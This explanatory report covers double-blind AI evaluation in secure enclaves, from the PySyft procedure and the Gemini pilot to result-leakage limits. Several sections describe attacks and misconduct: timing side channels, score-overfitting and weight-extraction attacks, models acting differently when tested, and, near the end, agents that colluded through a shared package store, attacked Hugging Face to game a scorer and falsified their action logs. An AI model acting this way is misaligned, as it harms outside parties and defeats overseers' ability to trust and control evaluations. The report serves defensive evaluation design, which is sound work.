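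An evaluator can instead split its questions among several hosts. If it divides 400 questions equally among four data centres, a break-in at one exposes 100. But the model owner would then have to put its weights in all four data centres, which makes their theft more likely.

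## Running an evaluation that neither side can see into

An enclave normally protects one customer from the company that runs the machine. In a double-blind evaluation, the model owner does not see the test items and the evaluator does not see the weights. The enclave then has two customers and must also protect them from each other. Encrypted memory can't do this, because the software in the enclave reads both sides' secrets unencrypted. The two sides therefore have to agree on exactly what that software does.

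Trask and colleagues explain the principle with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both read the program and check the enclave's attestation to confirm that it is running only that program. Then each sends in a balance. In an AI evaluation, the model weights and test items replace the balances, but the program is much longer and each side writes part of it.

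### The procedure in order

Suppose an evaluator has 400 secret questions and wants to know how often a company's chatbot gives a dangerous answer. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure for PySyft, open-source software that handles uploads, approvals and results when organisations compute on data they do not share. It comes from OpenMined, a US non-profit. The procedure has these steps:

1. Agree the purpose. The two sides settle what they will test and how, and sign whatever contract they need.
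2. Launch the enclave. One side rents the machine and pays for it. This gives it one privilege, the power to switch the enclave off. It could use that power to stop a test that was going badly, but the other side would notice.
3. Check the enclave. Each side verifies the attestation for itself.
4. Exchange mock assets, which are fakes in the same format as the real model and test items.
5. Upload the code and the secrets. Each side may black out parts of its code.
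6. Approve each other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both sides have agreed.
7. Run the test.
8. Release the results to one side or both, as the parties chose when they submitted the code.
9. Shut the enclave down, which makes anything left in its memory unreadable.

Mock assets let each side write code that has to work with something it may not see. The evaluator's mock could be five trivia questions in a file with the same columns as the real test. The model owner's could be a tiny program that accepts a question and returns random words. Mistakes are much easier to fix at this stage than once the code is in the enclave. *Confidential Inference Paper*, a design document published by Anthropic, points out that an enclave disables breakpoints, traces and other debugging tools. The mocks should also have realistic sizes. If the mock questions are ten words long and the real ones 3,000,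 code that works with the mocks may run out of memory in the real test. When the model uses a standard interface, the owner can name the interface instead of providing a mock.

In step 5 the secrets reach the enclave before anyone has approved the code, so both sides rely on PySyft to refuse unapproved programs. An earlier trial, in 2024, used a safer order, in which each organisation kept its secrets on its own server until both had approved the code. An evaluator with hazardous questions should insist on this order, because it can then withdraw before sending anything.

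The secrets also need protection on the way to the enclave. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes how a Stanford group built a private chat service on a confidential H100. The group found no ready-made code that protected messages all the way from a user's laptop to the GPU, so it had to write its own. PySyft is meant to save evaluators that work, but they then have to trust PySyft.

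### When the code is secret too

Step 6 is the hardest, because each side has to approve the other's code and neither may want to show it. The model owner's inference code, which uses the weights to answer questions, reveals how the model is built. The evaluator's grading code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. But if the evaluator approves inference code it has not read, that code could copy every question to the owner's servers.

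Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that secret code consists of small steps that are not secret. A language model's design may be valuable, but the code implements it by adding and multiplying tables of numbers with functions from public libraries such as PyTorch. The owner can therefore hide part of the code, provided that the hidden part calls only functions on an agreed allow-list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. OpenMined's syft-restrict program checks the hidden part when the owner submits it. The evaluator then receives the readable part and a signed statement that the rest uses only permitted functions.

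An allow-list for inference code might treat some common functions like this:

| What the hidden code calls | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two tables of numbers | Yes | It only changes numbers in memory |
| Turn raw scores into probabilities (softmax) | Yes | It only changes numbers in memory |
| Open a network connection | No | It could send the questions out directly |
| Write to a file | No | Another program could read the file and send it out |
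| Run a piece of text as code | No | The text could call any function at all |

The evaluator can hide parts of its grading code in the same way. Its list has to be stricter in one respect, because the grading code also must not reveal anything about the model's design.

An allow-list limits where hidden code can send data, but not what it calculates. Grading code that uses only arithmetic could report one of the model's weights as a score, so the parties have to restrict the results separately. Hidden inference code could also leak a question through its timing. It could do extra multiplications whenever the next bit of the question was a 1, and the host could measure the pauses from outside. At one bit per token, a 1,000-token answer would leak 125 characters of the question. The model owner would have to sabotage the code deliberately and, unless it is also the host, get the host's help.

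### The rehearsal of 2024

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports the first practical test of the procedure, run by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The test used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of the institute's confidential data.

Anthropic and the institute each ran a server that held its real asset and a mock version. The enclave was a third machine, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor using SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mocks and submitted it with three sets of rules, covering the inputs, the outputs and the run itself. Once both organisations had reviewed and approved the code and the rules, the two servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave, which ran the test, returned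 the results to the researcher and shut down. A shared log recorded every action so each side could check what the other had done.

Writing, approving and running the code took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that went to moving the data, running the model and delivering the results. People's work took up about 96% of the time, even though the model was old, the data were public and nothing was at stake. A real test would involve more code to read and lawyers and security staff to consult, so half an hour is better understood as a minimum.

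The participants said that the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like a web browser's padlock, which indicates that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates. That would help people who run many tests, but the indicator would be only as reliable as the checks behind it. In WhatsApp's system, for example, those checks had serious flaws.

The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a developer with an unpublished design would not have accepted.

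### The Gemini pilot of 2026

In July and August 2026, two evaluators used the procedure to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google did want to keep secret. One was Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The other was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for outside audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, announced AVERI in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

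AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. It used a selection from MLCommons's reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed. The selected prompts covered weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute used its own private set to test whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

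The test ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor using TDX and one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google streamed the weights into the enclave when the enclave started. Google's own model-serving software answered the prompts inside the enclave and exchanged data with the other programs there over a local channel that does not use the network.

AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses of either evaluator. Grading outside the enclave made the pilot simpler than the full design, because the enclave only had to produce answers. It also let AVERI keep its grading methods secret by not uploading them. Google had to let complete answers leave the enclave, but this exposed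 little because every customer of its API gets complete answers too. If a model's answers are hazardous, or its owner fears that somebody will use them to train a copy, the grading would have to take place inside the enclave.

Trask and colleagues believe that this was the first use of enclaves to protect one organisation's frontier-class weights and another's closed benchmark at the same time. "Frontier-class" is a generous term for the model, which Google described at its release in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 family. There is also a precedent in MedPerf, another MLCommons project, which has evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in the same Google service. But the pilot went well beyond the 2024 rehearsal, because a leak would now have harmed both sides.

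Neither the technical paper nor Google's announcement gives a score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale measurements. The pilot is therefore evidence that the procedure can work, but the public can't use it to judge how safe the model is.

The detailed accounts of the pilot all come from organisations that took part, so nobody without a stake in the method has yet confirmed that the prompts stayed secret. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an employer, and the first author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined, which makes the software. AVERI took no payment for the work, according to MINT Research. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their APIs, including Google DeepMind's. None of this suggests that the account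 is wrong, and the paper openly reports the pilot's shortcomings.

### What the evaluators still had to trust

The first shortcoming is that allow-listing, the hardest step of the procedure, was only partly complete in the one case where it mattered. To make all of its inference code checkable, Google would have had to run Gemini using only functions from open-source libraries. The project judged that too much engineering work, so parts of the code remained proprietary, and AVERI knowingly accepted that nobody outside Google could fully inspect those parts or restrict them to permitted functions.

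The operating system posed a similar problem. Google publishes its source code and the expected measurements, and an outside body has validated the process that builds it. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so outsiders can't reproduce it. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

Google was therefore the model owner, the host, the operating system supplier and the verifier. The table lists what AVERI needed to know and whom it had to believe.

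| What AVERI needed to know | Whom it had to trust |
|---|---|
| The processor and GPU are genuine and protect their memory | Intel and NVIDIA |
| The attestation report is authentic | Google |
| The operating system matches its published source code | Google, and whoever validated the build process |
| The proprietary inference code does not copy the prompts | Google |
| Nobody tampers with the server | Google's data-centre staff |

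A host acting alone can carry out the physical attacks of 2025, which makes it too optimistic to argue, as Trask and colleagues do, that an enclave's privacy fails only if the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. Their claim fits the pilot even less well, because the company that AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from also ran the machine and had written code that AVERI could not read.

Isaac and colleagues write in Google's announcement that the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the prompts did not pass in readable form through the ordinary API, where Google might have logged them and later trained on them. To read them, someone at Google would have had to defeat the protections deliberately. This is an improvement on a promise not to keep logs, which offers no protection against mistakes.

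The pilot offered much less protection against a deliberate attempt by Google to read the prompts. That risk was reasonable because MLCommons can replace them. But Isaac and colleagues expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies, whose questions may do lasting harm if they leak. An evaluator with such questions should insist on a neutral cloud, an operating system that outsiders can rebuild, and the right to check the chip maker's signature itself. If the model owner can't make all of its inference code checkable, the evaluator could ask for a specialist to read the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

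### How much slower an enclave is

The pilot's paper cites a slowdown of less than 5%, a figure NVIDIA published in 2023. The researchers did not measure the slowdown themselves. NVIDIA has since tested its newer B300 processors with Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model. Turning on the protection reduced the number of tokens per second by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. With a 7.5% reduction, a test that normally takes ten hours would take about 49 minutes longer.

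Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting the data and instructions that the main processor sends to the GPU. The GPU itself computes at nearly full speed. Each transfer adds delay, so a program that sends a few large pieces of work slows down less than one that sends many small pieces.

Measurements from outside NVIDIA are similar:

| Source | Model | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | B300 | 1.0–7.5% fewer tokens per second |
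| Rajore and colleagues | Llama2-7B, predicting one word | H100 | About 1% more time |
| Pour Demain | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Eight H200s | 6.7% more time |

Pour Demain is a Brussels think tank that works on AI policy. Its figure comes from McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a post by Tinfoil, the company whose enclaves Pour Demain used. The figure is therefore independent of the chip maker but not of the enclave vendor. Still, the three figures agree well enough that an evaluator can plan on a slowdown of less than 10% for ordinary questions and answers. Software around the enclave may add more. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source system for running models in enclaves, is one of the few projects to measure its own overhead separately from the hardware's.

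### Access to the model's internals

Some evaluators want to see more than a model's answers. They want to read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, or change them and see how the answer changes. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that many failures can be found only with this kind of access, which developers rarely give to outsiders because they fear their weights will leak.

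Pour Demain has designed a system that offers such access inside an enclave. Besides reading and changing activations, an evaluator could see which parts of the model handle each token and how strongly each part of the input affects the result. The system limits and monitors what the evaluator may take out, because activations can reveal weights. For example, if a step multiplies its input by one secret number, and the evaluator sees 3 go in and 21 come out, the secret number is 7. Real steps involve millions of weights, but someone who exported enough inputs and outputs could work them out in the same way.

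To test whether this is practical, Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1 in an enclave with vllm-lens, a tool from UK AISI that copies out activations. The protection slowed the run by 33% to 38%, compared with 6.7% when GLM-5.1 ran without the tool.

The copying itself causes little of the extra delay. To produce one token, a GPU carries out hundreds of operations. Software normally records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. A replay leaves no room for the tool to step in and copy activations, so vllm-lens has to switch the recording off. The main processor then sends each operation separately, and in an enclave each of these messages takes extra time. McCann-Sayles and Verma give timings that separate the two effects:

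| How the model ran | Without protection | With protection | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sequence, no tool | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11.1% |
| One operation at a time, no tool | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33.1% |
| One operation at a time, with vllm-lens | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38.3% |

These timings appear to come from a second model, which the post does not name. For GLM-5.1, the extra time with vllm-lens was 33.4%.

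Even without an enclave, reading the activations raised the time from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds, or about 3.5 times. The enclave then added another 38%. An evaluator who can accept the first increase can probably accept the second. The tool could also be made to keep the recording for most of the model and switch it off only for the layers under study, which would reduce both slowdowns, but neither Tinfoil nor Pour Demain has built this yet.

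### Models that need many processors

The Gemini pilot used one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, that GPU can hold at most 80 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because the software also needs memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 such GPUs.

NVIDIA's B200 and B300 servers can combine up to eight GPUs in one enclave and encrypt the links between them. Eight of the older H200s, as in Pour Demain's test, have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, so a single server can hold many large models. Trask and colleagues expect the leading models to need several servers, and they name clusters of confidential machines as their next goal.

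A cluster is harder to protect. The evaluator has to check the attestation of every machine in it, since one machine with the wrong software could expose all the data that passes through it. The machines also exchange data constantly. Encryption hides the content of these messages but not their timing or size, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that an observer could learn secrets about the model from such patterns. If a developer has divided a model's layers among four servers, for example, the host might see four bursts of traffic for each token and infer how the model is arranged. This would have been harmless in the Gemini pilot because Google was the host and already knew the arrangement. It becomes a problem when a model owner agrees to use somebody else's cloud, as a cautious evaluator would prefer.

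### Tests in which the model acts

Both trials had a model answer questions. Many newer tests instead give the model a task and tools, and let it work for hours. It may write and run programs, download software or search the web. These agentic tests conflict with the double-blind design, which protects secrets largely by cutting the enclave off from the network.

A web search can reveal a secret test task. For example, if a model has to find a particular fault in a particular type of door lock, searching for the lock and the fault would reveal the subject of the test to the search engine, even if the model didn't intend to leak anything. Restricting the model to approved websites helps little, because each site still receives whatever the model types into it.

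The allow-list does not solve this either, because it covers code that the parties submit before the run, while an agent writes new code during the run that may need to open files and connections. The parties can let it do so within a sandbox, a closed-off area of the enclave, and put everything the agent needs there in advance. This could be the faulty program and necessary libraries for a programming task, or a small network of simulated computers for a hacking exercise. A task that depends on the live web can't work this way, so the evaluator has to accept that outsiders may see parts of the task.

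A capable agent might also attack the test itself. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to change its weights, its sandbox or the software that runs the test, the enclave's measurement would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. But ordinary attestation records the software only as it loads, so it would not detect an agent that later broke out of its sandbox and changed the code. To stop such an agent, the parties would need extra software that keeps checking during the run, or a system whose files nobody can change after it starts.

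### From pilots to routine tests

According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than hardware speed. If an evaluator tests five versions of a model that differ only in their weights, the two sides can reuse the approved code and the contract, but a new type of test needs a new review.

Government bodies are well placed to write standard agreements and lists of permitted functions, and the United States has taken a first step. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI systems, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the partners will use PySyft and later software to study evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential for commercial,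 privacy or national security reasons. They intend the results to inform voluntary standards, including guidance on measuring AI's effects on work and productivity. The announcement describes planned research and reports no tests. CAISI was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

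NIST is also trying a simpler arrangement, a programme launched in July 2026 in which some participants submit unpublished datasets and others submit models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and promises that nobody will train a model on the data. The first tasks come from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Because NIST acts as a trusted intermediary, participants need not approve each other's code, but they all have to trust NIST with their confidential data or models. The programme will suit a university with an unpublished dataset better than a developer whose most valuable model would have to leave its own servers.

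Demand for such tests is likely to grow. MINT Research reports that an Illinois law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028. Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that such rules call for security and privacy in audits but give little detail on how to achieve them. Auditors and developers will have to settle the details in their contracts, including who hosts the enclave and how much of the code each side may hide.

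## Limiting what the results and the tested system reveal

An enclave keeps the host from reading a test while it runs, but it releases whatever the approved code is written to release. If that code sends the model owner the questions along with the model's answers, the questions are no longer secret, even though the enclave has worked correctly. The two sides therefore have to agree on both the code that will run and the results it will release.

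### How much a result can carry

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a result that can take *N* different values carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. On a test of 1,000 items that a model either passes or fails, the score can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000. That makes 1,001 values, so one score carries at most

log<sub>2</sub> 1,001 = 9.97 bits.

The table gives the limits for other results from the same test, assuming that each question is 600 characters long.

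| What leaves the enclave | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| "Pass" or "fail" for the whole test | 1 bit |
| The score, rounded to the nearest 5 percentage points | 4.4 bits |
| The exact score | 10 bits |
| Separate scores for ten topics of 100 items each | 67 bits |
| Pass or fail for every item | 1,000 bits |
| A full transcript | 4.8 million bits for the questions alone |

A list of passes and failures is of little use to a model owner who has never seen the questions, but an owner who has the questions and the model's answers can use it to rebuild much of the answer key. Each pass confirms an answer, and each failure rules one out.

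Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a short result isn't necessarily safe. Ten bits can reveal the answers to ten particular yes-or-no questions if someone has written the grading code to report those answers instead of a score. The people who approve the code have to check how it calculates the result as well as how short the result is.

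### Tuning a model to a test nobody has shown you

One score reveals very little about a hidden test, but a developer that gets a score for every new version of its model can gradually fit the model to the test. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) calls this a "slow information leak". *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on the contests built around the ARC-AGI puzzles, estimates that participants in four competitions had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks.

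Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far this can go. They describe an attack on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, where participants submit a list of answers and get back a score. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions it would work like this:

1. The attacker submits 1,000 sheets of random answers. Each scores about 50%, some slightly more and some slightly less.
2. The attacker keeps the sheets that scored at least 50%. On average these have about 512 right answers.
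3. For each question, the attacker takes the answer that most of those sheets gave.

The combined sheet scores about 71%, although the attacker has not read any of the questions. With only 100 random sheets, it would score about 57%. On new questions, it would still score 50%. Blum and Hardt prove that the score inflation grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of questions, until the attacker has most of the answers.

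The model owner in a double-blind evaluation can't submit answers directly, but it can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Suppose 20 versions would each get 70% of all possible questions right. If their mistakes were independent, the best score on a 1,000-item test would be about 72.7% by chance alone. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, so the real gain would be smaller. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. In its simulations, a developer with a weaker family of models could outrank one with a stronger family by privately testing several variants and publishing only the best.

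### Limits, rounding and the Ladder

The simplest remedy is to give out fewer scores. By default, Scale AI, a data company that ranks models on private tests, lists a model only if its developer has not already had a model tested on the same questions. It sometimes makes an exception for major launches and shows the result in grey. The company wants exceptions because the default rule keeps a developer's second model from appearing beside its first unless someone writes a new test.

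Another option is to keep two hidden sets. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 120 semi-private tasks for scores during the competition and 120 private tasks for the final result. According to the 2024 report, such a split "eliminates the risk of overfitting" to the private set. That is true within one competition if each team gets a single final score. If the organisers reuse the final set every year, the scores will again reveal information about it, though much more slowly.

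Rounding scores helps only if it is coarse. Blum and Hardt's proof covers any rounding finer than 1/√*n*, which is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 items, so rounding to whole percentages would not stop the attack. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places at the time.

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set step, and then rounds it to a multiple of that step. With a step of 5 points, a developer might see this:

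| Version | True score on the test | Score needed for an update | Score the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.3% | None | 60% |
| 2 | 63.8% | Above 65% | 60% |
| 3 | 66.2% | Above 65% | 65% |
| 4 | 69.9% | Above 70% | 65% |
| 5 | 58.0% | Above 70% | 65% |

The developer can't tell from its results that version 2 was better than version 1, or version 5 worse than version 4. Since the displayed score can rise only about 20 times, most submissions reveal almost nothing. For a step *η* (0.05 here) and *k* submissions, everything the developer sees fits into

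(1/*η* + 2) × log<sub>2</sub>(4*k*/*η*) bits.

The Ladder's feedback carries at most 285 bits over 100 submissions and 431 bits over 10,000. Exact scores could carry up to about 1,000 bits over 100 submissions and 100,000 bits over 10,000. The answer key to 1,000 yes-or-no questions holds 1,000 bits, so the Ladder could not reveal the whole key even after 10,000 submissions.

To test how much the Ladder harms honest participants, Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions. They used a version that sets its own step size from how much two submissions differ. Only a few places among the top ten changed, and the two rankings did not differ significantly in the statistical sense. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does no harm, but it doesn't measure how much the Ladder helps. The evidence for its benefit comes from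 the proofs and from a simulated attack, which inflated the Ladder's scores only slightly.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) simplifies the rule further by rounding every score to the nearest step and displaying the highest so far. Either version needs one record per developer. A company that submits under several names gets several ladders, so the evaluator has to know which company is behind each submission.

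### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on any single test item. A method has differential privacy with parameter *ε* if replacing one item changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e<sup>*ε*</sup>. Evaluators usually achieve this by adding random noise to the score.

Dwork and colleagues use such noise in an algorithm called Thresholdout. It needs a practice set that the developer can see and a hidden set of the same kind:

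1. The developer submits a model, and the software computes its score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, for example 1 percentage point plus some noise, the software returns the practice score. The developer learns only that the model does about equally well on the hidden set.
3. If they differ by more, the software returns the hidden score with noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
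4. When the budget reaches zero, the software stops answering.

A developer whose model has really improved rarely uses up the budget, so it can submit almost without limit, while one whose model fits the practice set too closely soon runs out.

With a budget of *B*, a noise level of *σ* and *n* hidden items, the algorithm has differential privacy with

*ε* = 2*B*/(*σn*).

For 1,000 items, a budget of 10 and noise that shifts a score by 2 points on average (*σ* = 0.02), *ε* is 1, so replacing one item can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 2.7. With 10,000 items, the maximum factor is 1.1.

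These guarantees suit large datasets better than expert-written tests. With the same noise and a budget of 10, the formula from Dwork and colleagues requires 20,000 items to guarantee that a hidden score stays within 5 points of the model's true ability. A test of dangerous capabilities may have a few hundred items, and a public practice set on the same subject could itself be hazardous. For such a test, it is more practical to allow one or two scores per released model and round them to the nearest 5 points.

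Coarse results make safety work harder, because a developer that learns only that its system scored 65% doesn't know what to fix. The evaluator can describe the weakness in general terms or write new examples of it, and save the original items for the next test.

### What outputs reveal about the model

The model owner's main worry is that the weights will leave the enclave hidden in the results. A limit on the total size of the output is easy to enforce, and it protects the weights well because they are far larger than the results. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A thousand answers of 3,000 characters each take up 3 megabytes, about 47,000 times less. Even if somebody had rigged the code so that every character carried stolen weights, one test would release a tiny fraction of them.

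The output is much larger if the evaluator also wants the probabilities behind each answer. A model that chooses among 50,000 tokens computes 50,000 scores for every token it writes. At four bytes per score, a thousand answers of 500 tokens each would produce 100 gigabytes of scores, almost as much data as the weights.

Attackers don't need anything like that much to learn something. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, through the ordinary API for less than $20. Their attack relies on the fact that this last layer turns a fairly short list of hidden numbers into a score for every token. Suppose there are two hidden numbers and three tokens, and the scores on three occasions are:

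| Occasion | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Token C's score always equals A's plus twice B's. An observer who notices this can conclude that only two hidden numbers lie behind the three scores, and learns something about the layer that produces them. The researchers similarly found that Ada used 1,024 hidden numbers and Babbage 2,048. They also worked out this number for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost under $2,000.

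The API showed only the few most likely tokens, but customers could reveal the others one after another by raising their scores. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The published result is now out of date for those models, and it exposed only one layer. The same risk still applies to an enclave whose approved code exports raw scores. The evaluator can avoid it by using the probabilities inside the enclave and releasing only the statistic calculated from them. Activations can reveal weights even more directly, and they can be kept inside the enclave in the same way.

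### Message sizes and timing

Someone who can't read a message may still learn from its length and when it arrives. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, refuses dangerous requests in 20 tokens and answers other requests in 400. A host that sees one response take 0.4 seconds and the next take 8 seconds can tell which request the model refused, even though both responses were encrypted. If the enclave sends each token as soon as the model produces it, the message sizes also reveal roughly how long each word is.

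Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, close the timing leak by making the model always generate the same number of tokens. The model pads its answer to that length, and the software removes the padding before anyone uses the answer. In their experiments, the fixed length was 32 tokens plus 16 for each query in a batch, enough only for short answers.

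Padding long answers wastes more time. In the example above, if the model refuses half of the requests, padding every answer to 400 tokens raises the average answer time from 4.2 seconds to 8 seconds. When nobody needs the answers during the run, an evaluator can waste less time and still hide the size of individual messages by keeping them all in the enclave and sending one padded file at the end. But the host can still time the processor's work on each question unless the model also pads its answers or handles many questions at once.

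### A monitor inside the enclave

Some uses of an enclave need the model to write free text about secret data, so a single score won't do. Two companies might want a model to compare their reports of misuse and describe the patterns they share, without quoting either company's customers. Duddu and He designed their Trusted Model Environment, published in September 2026, for tasks of this kind. It runs a language model in an enclave and adds two defences against secrets appearing in its output:

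- Before use, they retrain the model with a method called latent adversarial training. The training software disturbs the model's internal numbers in whatever way is most likely to make it reveal a secret, and trains it to withhold the secret anyway.
- During use, a second language model checks each answer. If it finds a secret, it rewrites the answer to remove it.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks: answering questions about a private document, finding the categories that several private collections have in common, and answering questions from a private database. Some queries were ordinary, some were adversarial (optimised to extract secrets), and some asked the model to describe a secret indirectly or spell it out. The table gives the share of outputs that disclosed a secret, across all models and tasks.

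| Type of query | Enclave without the defences | With both defences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0–21% | 0–4% |
| Adversarial | 49–100% | 0–4% |
| Indirect | 15–100% | 1–5% |

The first column is strong evidence that an enclave alone doesn't keep a model from repeating what it has read. The second column shows a large improvement, but a 4% rate still means 40 leaks in 1,000 answers.

For some queries, the checking matters more than the retraining. On the database task, retraining raised the share of indirect queries that got a secret out of Google's gemma-2-9b from 61% to 89%, counting only word-for-word leaks. Checking by the second model then cut that share to 5%.

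These figures probably understate the leaks. The researchers used an automatic tool to mark names, places, dates, email addresses and telephone numbers as secrets, so a leaked secret did not count if the tool had missed it, as Duddu and He acknowledge. A copy of Qwen3-8B, the same model that did the checking, judged whether secrets had leaked in paraphrase, and the two may miss the same leaks. A hazardous test question may also contain no name or number. The secret is then an idea, which is harder to mark and easier to rephrase.

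The defences also take time. The models answered a question about a document in 1.9 to 3.2 seconds, the check added 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite added another 29.4. A thousand answers that need no rewrite, processed one after another, would take about three hours instead of half an hour to an hour, though batching reduces this. The delay can also leak information. Unless the software hides it, a host operator who sees an answer take 40 seconds instead of 11 can guess that the monitor found a secret.

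Retraining poses a more basic problem for evaluations because it changes the model. Accuracy on general-knowledge and common-sense questions fell by 0.6 to 5.3 points. An evaluator wants to test the model that the public will use, and a rewritten answer is no longer that model's answer. The method is better suited to sharing information about threats. An evaluator should grade the original answers inside the enclave and use a monitor, if at all, only on the written report that leaves it.

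### What the tested system can keep

The system under test has to process the questions unencrypted to answer them. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so the model doesn't learn the questions during the test. Once the enclave shuts down, anything left in its memory is unreadable. If the parties also delete the working copy of the weights and every disk the test used, the system retains none of the questions.

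This no longer holds if data stored outside the model survives the run. An AI agent may save notes for later, and a program may log questions or store half-finished calculations to save time. The model owner may also train its next model on any transcripts it receives. The parties should list every place where the system can write data and wipe them all before the next test.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, much as the Volkswagen software did. An invented company name or a question with four neat options may be enough of a clue. Encryption can't prevent this because the clue is in the question itself, so the evaluator can only make its tasks look more like ordinary use.

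### Agents that went looking for their scorer

An agent may also try to find out how the test will grade it. In July 2026 OpenAI ran hacking exercises with many agents, some of which broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examines the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI.

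OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. Roughly 700 later took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. They had read the benchmark's published paper and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers.

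Some tested systems also studied how to alter the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It warns that the exact figures may be unreliable because its data were incomplete and there was so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes. The evidence is still clear enough to show that a grading rule needs as much protection from the tested system as the answers do.

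### Why an enclave does not contain an agent

These agents ran in sandboxes that shared a service, and putting each sandbox in an enclave would not have fixed that. If the approved software includes a connection to a shared package store, the attestation will be valid even while an agent misuses that connection.

Encryption can make an agent harder to supervise. On an ordinary server, the host's security staff can inspect a suspicious program's memory and files. If the program runs in an enclave, they can see only how much data goes in and out and how hard the processor is working, so they may not know that they should switch the machine off, even though they can.

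The parties therefore have to contain the agent themselves. In addition to a sandbox stocked in advance and software that keeps checking during the run, they should:

- Give the agent no connection to anything that other agents can write to.
- Run the scorer in a separate enclave that accepts a finished answer and sends nothing back.
- Have software outside the agent's sandbox record its actions as they happen, in a log that the agent can't change. The log will contain the test items, so the evaluator should hold the key to it.

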